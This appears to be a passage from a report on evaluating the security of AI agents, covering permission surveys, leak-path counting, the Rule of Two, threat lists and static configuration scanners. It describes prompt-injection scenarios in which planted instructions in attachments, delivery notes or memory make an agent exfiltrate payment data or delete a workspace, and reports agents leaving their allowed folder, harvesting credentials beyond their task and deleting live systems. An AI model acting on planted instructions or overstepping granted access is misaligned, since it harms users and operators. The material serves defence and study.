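A server can have OAuth and still use it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaws concerned dynamic client registration, which lets a new program sign itself up with the server without a person's approval, and they appeared on 96.6 percent of the servers. Many of the 325 flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 are a small and unusual part of the 2,428 OAuth servers. The researchers could test only servers that allow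 dynamic client registration, and they had to drop 316 because strict company access controls kept them out, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be in the sample.

### Permissions that developers give to coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code usually run on a developer's computer, where no one can scan them from outside. The security company UpGuard (2026) studied them through Claude Code's "don't ask again" settings files, which some developers upload to GitHub with their projects. UpGuard collected 18,470 of these files and counted the commands that each file allowed the agent to run without asking.

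| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with `find`, which can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| Delete files with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Download or upload data with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a shared project with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node.js | 14.4% |
| Open a command shell and run anything | 2.6% |

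Only 1.1 percent of the files contained any rule that forbids a command.

The figure for deletion is probably too low. Because `find` can run other commands, a developer who allows it has also allowed deletion, perhaps without realising. Counting these cases, at least 29 percent of files permit deletion. Permission to run any Python program also allows deletion.

The sample consists of developers who published a file that, as UpGuard points out, developers normally keep private. It probably misses companies that keep their projects private, as well as the most careful users, since a developer who approves every command by hand may have no saved permissions to upload. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) reports that one in five developers had enabled high-risk actions, but the sample counts files, and one developer with five projects may account for five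 of them. Salmon also notes that UpGuard sells a product for finding overly broad permissions.

UpGuard measured what agents were allowed to do, not whether files were deleted or attacks succeeded. Some of these developers may have run the agent in an isolated copy of the project, where a deletion would do little harm.

The same settings files have exposed some working credentials. Apiiro's count of 1,122 leaked secrets came without the number of projects, but the security firm Lakera gives a total for packages on npm, a registry where developers publish JavaScript code. As bdtechtalks reports in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. Working credentials appeared in 33 of the files, or one in 13. Those files were in 30 packages, or about one in 1,550 of those scanned. Anyone could have copied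 the credentials, but Lakera's figures do not show whether anyone did.

### Configuration errors that agents make

A coding agent can also create a misconfiguration in the software it is working on. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for such failures in 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports of problems from users of coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which reports concerned safety and selected 789. Human reviewers confirmed 547 of these as real failures in ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

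They classed "Tool & API Misconfiguration" as a contributing factor in 134 of the 547, or 24.5 percent. A failure can have several contributing factors, so some of these 134 may also be counted under others. The label mostly describes agents that set up a connection from what they learned in training without checking the system they were working on, which is different from "misconfiguration" in the sense of excess access. In one case, an agent added a storage library to a live service without checking that the library could run there. The service crashed and the developer had to restore an earlier version, but nobody gained extra access.

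Other categories in the study relate more directly to access. In 100 of the failures (18.3 percent), the agent got around an explicit limit, for example by leaving the folder it was supposed to work in. Secrets leaked in 44 of the failures. In one case, a developer asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and sent them in a request, which left them in an outside company's logs. The agent could do this because it had access to the settings file, and the task did not require that access.

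None of these percentages is a failure rate, because Al Hasan and Biswas had no count of the sessions in which agents worked without trouble. They state that they cannot estimate how likely a task is to fail. People are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a small one, which helps explain why the reviewers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65 percent of the failures, but they may also account for much of the agents' use.

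*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, covers more than 7,200 public reports. Cyera's researchers verified 344 of them as business-relevant cases of damage by agents, and 188 of these involved no outside attacker. According to NHI Mgmt Group, Cyera put 59 incidents in a category that combines poor access control, bypassed safeguards and agents gaining extra rights. To tell whether poor access control makes incidents more likely, we would also need to know how common it is among businesses that had no incident.

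### Do broad permissions cause incidents?

*The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) by Teleport, a company that sells access control for computer systems, does include organisations without incidents. A market research firm telephoned 205 people in charge of infrastructure security in December 2025. They worked in seven industries, at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees, all in the US according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76 percent reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17 percent of those whose AI systems had access appropriate to the task.

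Teleport does not give the sizes of the two groups, but they can be estimated roughly from its other figures. Overall, 59 percent of organisations reported an incident. If *p* is the share with broad permissions and every organisation belongs to one of the two groups, then 0.76*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) = 0.59, so *p* is about 0.71. That makes about 146 organisations with broad permissions and 59 with narrow ones, and the 17 percent is about ten organisations. Chance alone would hardly ever produce so wide a gap between groups of this size, but the 17 percent is imprecise. If the sample was random, the true figure could easily be 10 or 28 percent.

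The calculated 71 percent is close to the 70 percent of respondents who told Teleport that their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. Teleport may have used this answer to form the groups. If so, most of the "over-privileged" organisations had given their systems only slightly more access, since 51 percent of respondents answered "slightly" and 19 percent "significantly". If broad access causes incidents, the organisations that answered "significantly" should have had the highest incident rate, but Teleport did not publish separate rates for the two answers.

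Respondents judged their own organisations' permissions after any incident had happened. A security chief whose agent has just deleted a database has good reason to conclude that it had too much access, while one with an identical agent and no incident may describe the access as appropriate. This alone could produce a large gap even if the permissions at both organisations were the same.

They also decided for themselves what counted as an incident. Only 35 percent of organisations had a confirmed incident, and another 24 percent suspected one. Even if all the suspected incidents were in organisations with broad permissions, excluding them would lower that group's rate from 76 to about 42 percent, still well above 17 percent. Counting suspected incidents could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The definition matters in other surveys too. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left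 exposed by AI agent access, study finds* describes a survey in which 65 percent of organisations said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, but only 29 percent reported measurable harm. The other 36 percent had near-misses.

Organisations that use more AI may have both broader permissions and more incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that every agent has a 5 percent chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions. A company with 4 agents then has about a 19 percent chance of at least one incident, and a company with 28 agents has about a 76 percent chance. If companies with more agents also tend to grant more access, a survey will show a gap like Teleport's even though permissions had no effect.

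Teleport's explanation of another result supports this possibility. Organisations that were confident about their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72 percent, against 33 percent for the rest. Pitts (2026) suggests in *2026 Research*, on Teleport's blog, that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex agents that they haven't yet secured. The same could be true of organisations with broad permissions. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a survey by FusionAuth, another vendor, that also found the most incidents among the organisations that felt most prepared.

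Industry can explain only part of the gap. Incident rates ranged from 36 percent in media and entertainment to 84 percent in financial services. If permissions made no difference within any industry, the group with narrow permissions would have a rate of at least 36 percent, whatever its mix of industries. Its actual rate was 17 percent. Confidence alone can't explain the gap either, because even the less confident organisations had a rate of 33 percent. Several factors together might still explain it. Teleport calls access the most predictive factor it found, but it published no analysis of the factors together. It also published no incident rates by company size, which could matter because a large company has more systems in which something can go wrong.

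Differences in how well organisations detect incidents could distort the result in either direction. An organisation with detailed logs may know both that its agents have too much access and that one of them misused it, while an organisation without logs reports neither, which would exaggerate the gap. But careful organisations may have narrow permissions as well as good logs, and would then find more of their incidents, so the reported gap would be too small. Detection is a widespread problem, as more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

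Teleport has a commercial interest in the answer, since its products are meant to replace the broad, long-lived credentials it warns about in the survey. That interest may have influenced which questions the company asked and how it described the results, though it doesn't make the figures false. Teleport (2026) announced in its press release that over-privileged systems "drive" higher incident rates. Pitts goes further, writing that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". The survey can't establish either causal claim, because respondents reported on permissions and incidents in the same phone call.

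A better argument for narrow permissions than the survey is that an agent cannot delete a database if it has no right to, directly or through another tool, however often the model makes mistakes. But we don't know how many incidents depend on access the agent didn't need. Least privilege would not stop a refund agent from paying the wrong customer, for example, because the agent needs permission to issue refunds. Builders therefore have good reason to remove unneeded access, though they can't count on it to reduce incidents by a factor of 4.5.

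### What would settle the question

A better study would take permissions from the agents' actual settings at the start, before anyone knew which agents would have an incident. It would then follow the agents for perhaps a year and record how many tasks each one performed. Reviewers who did not know the permissions would identify incidents from the logs and count near-misses, exposed data and actual damage separately. This would address hindsight bias and differences in how much the agents were used, though careful organisations might still differ from careless ones in other ways.

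Random assignment would remove that problem as well. A company that plans to narrow the permissions of all its agents over several months could do so in random order and compare the agents it had changed with those still waiting. This would not lengthen the rollout, so no agent would keep its excess access past the planned end date. For open MCP servers, researchers could set up decoys with invented customer records and log every attempt to use them. This would measure how soon attackers find such a server and what they do with it, which neither of the MCP studies tried to measure.

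The smaller the effect, the larger the trial needed to detect it. If narrow permissions cut the share of organisations with an incident from 76 to 17 percent, a trial with a dozen or so organisations in each group would probably detect the difference. Detecting a drop in the yearly incident rate per agent from 4 to 2 percent would take about 1,100 agents in each group. Few companies have that many similar agents, but a platform that hosts agents for thousands of customers might.

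## Listing the components, permissions and data flows

An evaluation starts with a list of everything the agent can reach, ideally made before the builder connects the agent to live systems. Dropping a tool at that stage only requires deleting a line from a plan, whereas dropping it after staff rely on it requires someone to redesign their work. An early list also gives reviewers a baseline for later versions. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that many dangerous changes to an agent are visible in its configuration before they cause an incident.

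### Making the list

Suppose the mail-order shop plans a help-desk agent that answers customers' emails and sorts out problems with couriers. The reviewer first lists every component, with its version, its owner and where it came from. The components include the model, the system prompt, the host software, the memory, every data source, and every tool on every MCP server. The reviewer records the version because a supplier may change a tool after the review, and the owner because that person has to deal with the change.

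Next, the reviewer records whose identity each connection uses and whether it can read, write, delete or send. "Uses the payment database" is too vague, because it could describe both an account that can only look up payments and one that can erase them. The reviewer should also note on whose behalf the agent is acting. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

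The reviewer then marks every place where outsiders can enter text that the agent will read. For the invented help-desk agent, the main part of the list might look like this:

| Part | Whose account it uses | What it can do | Who can put text in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails | The agent's | Read | Anyone |
| Files attached to emails | The agent's | Read | Anyone |
| Delivery notes | The agent's | Read | Couriers |
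| Customer records | The agent's | Read | Staff |
| Payment history | The builder's | Read, write, delete | Staff |
| Staff directory | The agent's | Read | Staff |
| Supplier contracts | The agent's | Read | Staff |
| Email tool | The agent's | Send to any address | – |
| Text-message tool | The agent's | Send to any number | – |

The list shows two errors before anyone has run the agent. The connection to the payment history uses maker credentials, so the agent can delete payments even though it only needs to look them up. The email tool can write to any address, but the agent only needs to reply to customers.

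### Counting the leak paths

The reviewer now traces how data could get from the shop's systems to an outsider. For example, a customer could attach a file with a hidden instruction that makes the agent look up other people's payments and email the details to that customer. This path needs an untrusted input, a sensitive data source and an outbound channel, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

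The agent has three untrusted inputs (emails, attachments and delivery notes), four sensitive data sources and two outbound channels. Any input can combine with any source and any channel, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible leak paths. Removing the text-message tool would leave 12 paths (3 × 4 × 1), while removing the supplier contracts instead would leave 18 (3 × 3 × 2).

Separating the agent's tasks can remove more paths without removing any tools. A session is a run of the agent that starts with none of the text from earlier runs. Suppose the builder uses one kind of session for customers and another for couriers:

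| Session | Untrusted inputs | Sensitive sources | Outbound channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Emails, attachments | Customer records, payment history | Email | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Couriers | Delivery notes | Staff directory, supplier contracts | Text message | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Separating the sessions reduces the number of possible paths from 24 to 6. For example, an instruction in a customer's email can no longer reach the supplier contracts. This works only if the host software enforces the separation and the sessions exchange no text. If both sessions can read and write the same memory, a planted instruction or a customer's record can pass between them, and all 24 paths are possible again.

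The number of paths does not measure risk. Moving the staff directory and the supplier contracts into one database cuts the count from 24 to 18, but an attacker can still steal the same data. The count stays at 24 if the builder restricts the email tool to customers' registered addresses, though this makes stealing data by email much harder. An attacker can also use one planted instruction to request data from all four sources at once, so the 24 paths are not independent chances of a leak.

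The count also depends on the list being complete. If customers can edit their delivery address on the shop's website, and the site saves it in the customer records, those records are a fourth untrusted input and the total becomes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. The paths are more useful for deciding what to block or test than as a score.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quicker screen that requires no counting. It asks whether an agent, within one session, can:

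- process untrustworthy inputs (A)
- access sensitive systems or private data (B)
- change state, meaning alter something outside the conversation, or communicate externally (C).

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, so a person has to approve its actions or the builder needs another reliable way to validate them. The third property also covers actions that send no data out, such as cancelling an order.

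In Meta's example, an attacker targets an email assistant with a spam message. The builder can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or B by running it without access to real private data. The builder can remove C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

The shop's help-desk agent has all three properties, and so does each session in the table above. Separating customers from couriers removed three-quarters of the paths, but under Meta's rule both sessions still need supervision.

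A different split would pass, in which one session reads the incoming text but has no access to private data and no way to send anything. It can output only an order number and one of ten fixed request types, and ordinary software rejects anything else. A second session then looks up the order and replies. The software also has to check that the order belongs to the sender, because an attacker could supply someone else's order number. If the first session output a free-text summary instead, the second session would have all three properties again.

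Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent can browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Since the text from the internet is still in the session, the builder should also block changes to the internal systems. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent delete records, even though the agent couldn't send them anywhere.

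Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail, such as when a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta's examples of acceptable designs include a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted data. Amazon's Kiro apparently fit that description when it deleted a live environment, so it would have satisfied the rule.

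### Threat modelling

Reviewers use threat modelling to find harms other than leaks. They start from a description of the system and work out who could cause harm, deliberately or by accident, how, and what would stop them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* advises organisations to do this before deploying any agent, using the OWASP list as a starting point.

OWASP (2025) published that list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, in December 2025. Unlike OWASP's list for web applications, it has no separate category for misconfiguration, but six of its ten categories depend closely on how the builder sets up the agent. The table summarises these six and adds a question for the help-desk agent. The summaries are based on Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* and *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders.

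| OWASP category | What can happen | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Can the email tool write to any address? |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Someone gains access through inherited roles or stored credentials | Which connections use the builder's account? |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | An outside tool or agent is malicious, or becomes so | Who can add or update a tool? |
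| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent runs harmful code | Can any tool run code, and on which machine? |
| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | False or hostile text in memory affects later tasks | Do customers share a memory? |
| Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | How does each agent verify the sender? |

The other four are agent goal hijack (ASI01), cascading failures (ASI08), human–agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). These mostly describe an attack or its consequences, although the agent's permissions affect how much damage they do. Where to divide the two groups is a matter of judgement, since a shared account can help a failure spread from one agent to another.

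OWASP developed the list with more than 100 experts. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten categories. It gives no frequencies, so reviewers can use the list to think of possible failures but not to judge which are most likely.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is maintained by the American non-profit MITRE and has several entries on agent configuration. *Discover AI Agent Configuration* describes how an attacker can learn about an agent's configuration by asking it "What tools do you have access to?" *AI Agent Configuration* covers attackers collecting publicly accessible configuration files, which can contain credentials and system prompts. The security company Zenity, which contributed to the catalogue, also lists stealing credentials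 from an agent's configuration on a system the attacker has already entered.

MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* describes attackers who change an agent's configuration file. The change persists after the running agent stops and affects every agent that shares the file. The reviewer should therefore list the configuration file as a component and record who can edit it. If the help-desk agent can write to the folder that holds its own settings, a planted instruction could cause it to remove its own restrictions.

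MITRE also uses the catalogue to study real attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how a team matched incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous oversight, to ATLAS techniques. The team wanted to find the techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one can stop several attacks. But ATLAS is about attackers, so a reviewer who uses only ATLAS could overlook an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

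Threat modelling should produce a written list of harms, each specific enough to test. "The agent might leak data" doesn't tell a tester what to do. For the help-desk agent, the list could include:

- A customer hides an instruction in an attachment and receives another customer's payment history by email.
- The agent deletes a genuine payment while trying to correct a duplicate, with no attacker involved.
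- A courier writes an instruction in a delivery note, and the agent texts a supplier's prices to an outside number.

Testers can try each of these later, but the builder can already prevent the second by replacing the maker credentials with an account that can only read payments.

### Bills of materials for agents

A spreadsheet is enough for one agent, but a company with many agents needs lists in a standard format that software can compare. Software companies already use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs for the programs that contain that package. But an SBOM might list an agent's email library and not show whether the agent may send email without approval.

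In 2026, several research groups proposed bills of materials for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample entry for an MCP server. The entry lists the server's name, version, permissions, last audit date and hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If the file changes, so does the hash. The survey presents this as a concept, without software to produce it or a ratified standard. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar record for skills, which are packaged abilities that a builder can add to an agent. The record uses CycloneDX, an existing format, so companies can read it with security software they already have.

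Dutta and Moharir's version focuses on what an agent is allowed to do. It records the agent's autonomy, tools, memory and credentials, the actions that need approval, and the logs that investigators would need after an incident. A builder can mark a field "unknown" instead of leaving it out, so the reviewer can see what still needs checking.

Dutta and Moharir wrote such records for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software identified all 33. This shows that it can compare two records correctly, but it would not detect a tool that a builder added to the agent without updating the record. They acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations. They also computed risk scores with two methods, which ranked the agents similarly but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46 percent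 of the time. The scores may help a company decide which agents to review first, but they are a poor basis for approving an agent.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, which has two layers. The static layer lists the agent and its code, model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory, all of which investigators can collect before the agent runs. The run-time layer records what happens during a task, including the agent's inputs, goals, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which decision led the agent to use which tool.

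In one test by Li and colleagues, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it in long-term memory and ran it in a later session. With both layers, the researchers could trace the deletion back to the original message. Only the static layer exists before release. It would show that the agent has long-term memory and a tool that can run commands, which is enough to suggest testing for this attack. The researchers staged all four attack scenarios themselves, so the results don't measure how often the method would miss a real attack.

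An inventory also has to show which agent has which tool. If a project has a chat agent and a refund agent, a list that says only "two agents, one payment tool" doesn't show whether the chat agent can pay out money. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing inventory programs on 100 projects, and none of them linked agents to their tools. One listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or tools. The paper's own program, which analyses source code, found 403 links between agents and the tools or other capabilities they could use.

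### How inventories fail

Some tools can do things their descriptions omit. Li and colleagues tested a skill that appeared to look up the weather but also read private files, sent them to an outside server and deleted local data. A list based on the skill's description would include only the weather lookup. A hash would not reveal the other actions either, because it only shows whether the file has changed since the review, and this skill was malicious from the start. The reviewer has to find out what the skill's account and host machine allow it to do.

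An agent can also inherit access that nobody meant to give it. Sotiropoulos describes a hypothetical coding agent with a powerful GitHub key. When it hands a task to an agent with fewer rights, it accidentally passes the key along. An attacker can then ask the second agent to make a private project public. A list of the permissions the builder gave each agent would not show that the second agent has the key. The Australian Signals Directorate also lists unintended role inheritance as a way agents can gain excess access. For each account, the reviewer should query the service for the account's full rights, including those it gets from groups, and check whether agents can pass keys to one another.

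Other tools may not exist at the time of the review. Some agents load tools or connect to other agents while running, and the owner of an MCP server can add a tool after the builder has approved the server. Wang and colleagues examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but had triggered no warning from their program, and found that the program had missed a risk in 9 of them. Tools attached at run time and custom code around tools were among the main causes. A builder can limit this problem by having the host software accept only the tools on the reviewed list.

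An inventory may also leave out whole agents. An employee can build one in a low-code product without telling the security team, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that some systems create sub-agents by themselves to handle parts of a task. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an outside attacker registers a fake agent with a description copied from a genuine one, and the other agents begin sending it messages.

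The reviewer can compare the inventory with records that other systems already keep, such as the keys each service has issued, the accounts that have logged in recently and the bills from model providers. These records may reveal agents that the builders left off their list because they had forgotten them or never knew about them. If the payment service has issued five keys to agents and the inventory accounts for only four, the reviewer should find out who is using the fifth before approving anything else that connects to the service.

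## Checking code and configuration without running the agent

Once the reviewer has listed what an agent can reach, software can check many of the settings. A static check inspects code and configuration without running the agent. It needs no model or test accounts and can't accidentally issue a refund, so a builder can repeat it after every change. It can also find faults in parts of the agent that a test run never uses.

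Programmers have long checked ordinary software this way. Semgrep and Bandit, for example, search code for patterns that often cause security holes. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar program for agents. The program reads an agent's Python code and configuration files and applies 57 rules, which together cover every category in OWASP's list of agent risks.

### How Agent Audit reaches a finding

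Agent Audit looks for tool functions, which are the functions that the model can call. Programmers usually have to mark them, for instance by writing `@tool` on the line above, and Agent Audit recognises 12 such marks. Tool functions matter because the model writes their inputs, and a stranger's text may have influenced those inputs. A risky line in a tool function starts with a confidence score of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function.

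The program then traces untrusted data to dangerous operations, a method called taint analysis. Suppose the shop's agent has a tool for printing parcel labels. The model supplies a file name, and the tool puts it into a command. If the file name ends with a second command, such as one that deletes a folder, the computer may run that as well. Agent Audit marks the file name as untrusted, follows it from one variable to the next, and reports a finding if the name reaches the command.

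If the code cleans the file name before using it, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20, so 0.90 becomes 0.18. One kind of cleaning puts the name in quotation marks so that the computer doesn't treat any of it as a command. Agent Audit also counts a type check as cleaning, but this is much weaker protection because a hostile command is text and passes a check that the file name is text.

To find secrets such as passwords and keys, Agent Audit checks the files against more than 40 patterns, including the opening characters of well-known key types. It then measures how random each match is to distinguish real keys from placeholders such as "your-key-here", which are less random. It also lowers the score of any match in a test or example file.

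MCP configuration files contain settings and no program code, so Agent Audit parses them as structured data. It handles nine formats, extracting each server, the folders it can open and the values it receives, and applies separate rules to each. According to Zhang and colleagues, Semgrep and Bandit treat these files as opaque data. Other Agent Audit rules check for excess rights on the host machine, such as permission to run administrator commands without a password.

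Finally, Agent Audit labels findings that score at least 0.92 "block", those that score at least 0.60 "warn" and those that score at least 0.30 "info", and hides the rest. Without further adjustments, the label-printing fault would score 0.90 and get a warning, and the cleaned version would score 0.18 and be hidden. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment, and the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that nine in ten such findings are real.

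### One file with three faults

Suppose the shop's agent has to read the returns policy, and the builder connects it to an MCP server that opens files. The invented configuration below has three faults.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "shop-files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@parcelhelp/files@1.4.2", "/"],
      "env": { "PAYMENT_KEY": "sk-7Qm2xV9..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The `args` line names the package to download and run, followed by the folder it may open. A single slash means the whole disk. The `env` line passes the package a key for the payment service.

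| Rule | Value that triggers it | What the rule reports |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT-029 | `"/"` | The server's file access is too broad |
| AGENT-030 | `@parcelhelp/files` | The server comes from an unverified source |
| AGENT-031 | `PAYMENT_KEY` | The configuration exposes a sensitive value |

Each finding includes the rule's number, the file and the text that triggered the rule. The sample report in *agent-audit*, Agent Audit's own guide, shows only the first few characters of a key, so the report doesn't leak the key again.

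The builder can fix the first fault by replacing the slash with the folder that holds the returns policy. To fix the second, someone has to review the package or choose one from a known publisher. A file server doesn't need a payment key, so the builder should delete the `env` line, and also replace the key if anyone else could have read the file.

### What the test of Agent Audit shows

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples with 42 known faults. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, so 87 percent of its alerts were real. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) give detection rates for each group of faults, which correspond to these counts:

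| | Known faults | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and code execution | 19 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| MCP and other components | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Data, secrets and logins | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total found | 42 | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| False alarms | – | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The general-purpose programs were reasonably good at finding dangerous code but found none of the faults in the MCP group. A builder who already uses one on the company's other software can't assume it will catch faults in an agent's settings.

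The paper lists 11 hits and 26 misses for Bandit, which total 37 faults instead of 42, and its detection rate of 29.7 percent is 11 out of 37. The row probably comes from an older benchmark, since the project's website, Agent Audit's *Security linting for AI agents*, gives the same rate for a February version with only 19 samples. Out of 42 faults, Bandit's rate would be 26.2 percent, which hardly affects the comparison.

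A more serious limitation is that the same people wrote Agent Audit and the benchmark. They included faults that Agent Audit misses, one of them because they had not yet written a rule for it. But people who build a scanner are likely to think of the faults it looks for. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting alerts from static checkers, also warns that these programs tend to find planted faults better than real ones.

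Agent Audit's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, falls as the material it scans becomes more realistic. It was 98.5 percent on artificial test files and 87 percent on the benchmark. The project reports 80 percent on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. Agent Audit scanned 18,899 skills there and produced 13,947 findings, according to USC's *agent-audit*. At 80 percent precision, about 2,800 of those findings would be false alarms.

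Other tools also do best in tests run by their own developers, which are not independent comparisons. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a new scanner called SCAN-MCP had the highest precision, 83 percent, on a sample of 100 MCP servers. A rival program made only two reports, and both were wrong.

### Following data beyond one function

Agent Audit's taint analysis stops at the end of each function. If the label-printing tool passes the file name to a second function, and that function runs the command, Agent Audit can't trace the file name to the command. Agents also have connections that don't appear in the code as ordinary calls. For example, a programmer may give one agent web search and let it hand tasks to another agent that can send email, and the framework connects the two when they run.

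AgentFlow, the program by Wang and colleagues that links agents to their tools, traces data across the whole system. It draws a graph of the agents, prompts, tools and memory, with a line wherever data or control could pass between them. It reports a risk if a prompt can influence an agent that can use a sensitive tool and fill in the tool's inputs. In the example, it could trace text from the first agent through the second to the email tool, and would record whether a person has to approve the email.

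Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 projects and found such a path in 238 of them (4.4 percent). They checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed, but they considered the tool at its end too limited to count. In 13 of those 25 cases, the tool only read local files. That is a questionable reason to dismiss a report, since reading a private file is harmful if the same agent can also send email.

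*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which examines one sensitive operation at a time. It gathers more evidence about each operation than AgentFlow, which traces the whole agent. Cui compares three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, the code replaces the input with a fixed value, so the agent can't influence the command. The third accepts only inputs on an approved list. A scanner that searches only for the command would report all three the same way, while AgentSecGraph records where the input comes from, whether it reaches the command and what might restrict it.

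Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 projects. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or deleting a file. It found a possible path from an input to 41 percent of them and a possible safeguard on 13 percent. It found such paths least often for some of the most common agent actions. It found them for only 11 percent of calls to external tools and 2 percent of browser actions, compared with 84 percent of operations that write files.

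These operations need review, but most may be harmless. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests and confirmed one vulnerability. Another case is awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards or limits on their use that ruled out a vulnerability under the conditions tested. Cui did not pick the 22 at random, so these results can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 operations are dangerous.

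*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a flow chart and checks the order of its steps. It looks for steps that lead nowhere and for sensitive tools that the agent can use without human approval. To find those tools, it removes every approval step from the chart and checks whether any route still leads to a sensitive tool. A test run would miss such a route unless the agent happened to take it.

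Agentproof found structural faults in 5 of 18 workflows written for its evaluation with typical mistakes, and no human approval step in 10. These results show what the program can detect, not how common the faults are. For one of the four frameworks it supports, Agentproof recognises an approval step by looking for "human" in the step's name. It would therefore overlook a step called "manager_approval", and could presumably accept one called "human_review" that involves no human review.

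Checking for a single kind of problem can give more reliable results. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a program that looks only for loops in which an agent could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. The program checks whether a limit covers the whole loop, because a project can have a maximum number of steps in one place and an endless loop in another. It reported 74 cases in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them.

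### Warnings inside the platform

Programs such as AgentFlow need source code, so they can't examine a low-code agent that an office worker has built by filling in forms. The platform has to check these agents itself. Copilot Studio runs an automatic security scan while the builder is working and again at publication. Microsoft lists this scan as a protection against three of its ten common misconfigurations: sharing with large groups, requiring no login and using maker credentials.

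The second warning is useful because a builder may have turned off the login weeks earlier and forgotten. But the builder of Microsoft's help-desk agent, who thought the agent didn't need a login, would probably dismiss both warnings.

For the other seven misconfigurations, Microsoft relies on administrators' policies, advice to builders and searches by the security team. It provides ready-made searches for unencrypted web requests, emails whose recipient the model fills in, and keys in an agent's definition. These searches also work without running the agent, but somebody has to start them. If the security team searches once a month, an agent with a key in its definition could be in use for weeks before anyone notices.

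### Checking each change against a baseline

A service such as GitHub can run a check whenever someone proposes a change to shared code. Agent Audit's guide includes a short file that sets this up. The builder chooses how serious a finding must be to fail the check, and GitHub shows the findings beside the code. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, so the scan adds little delay.

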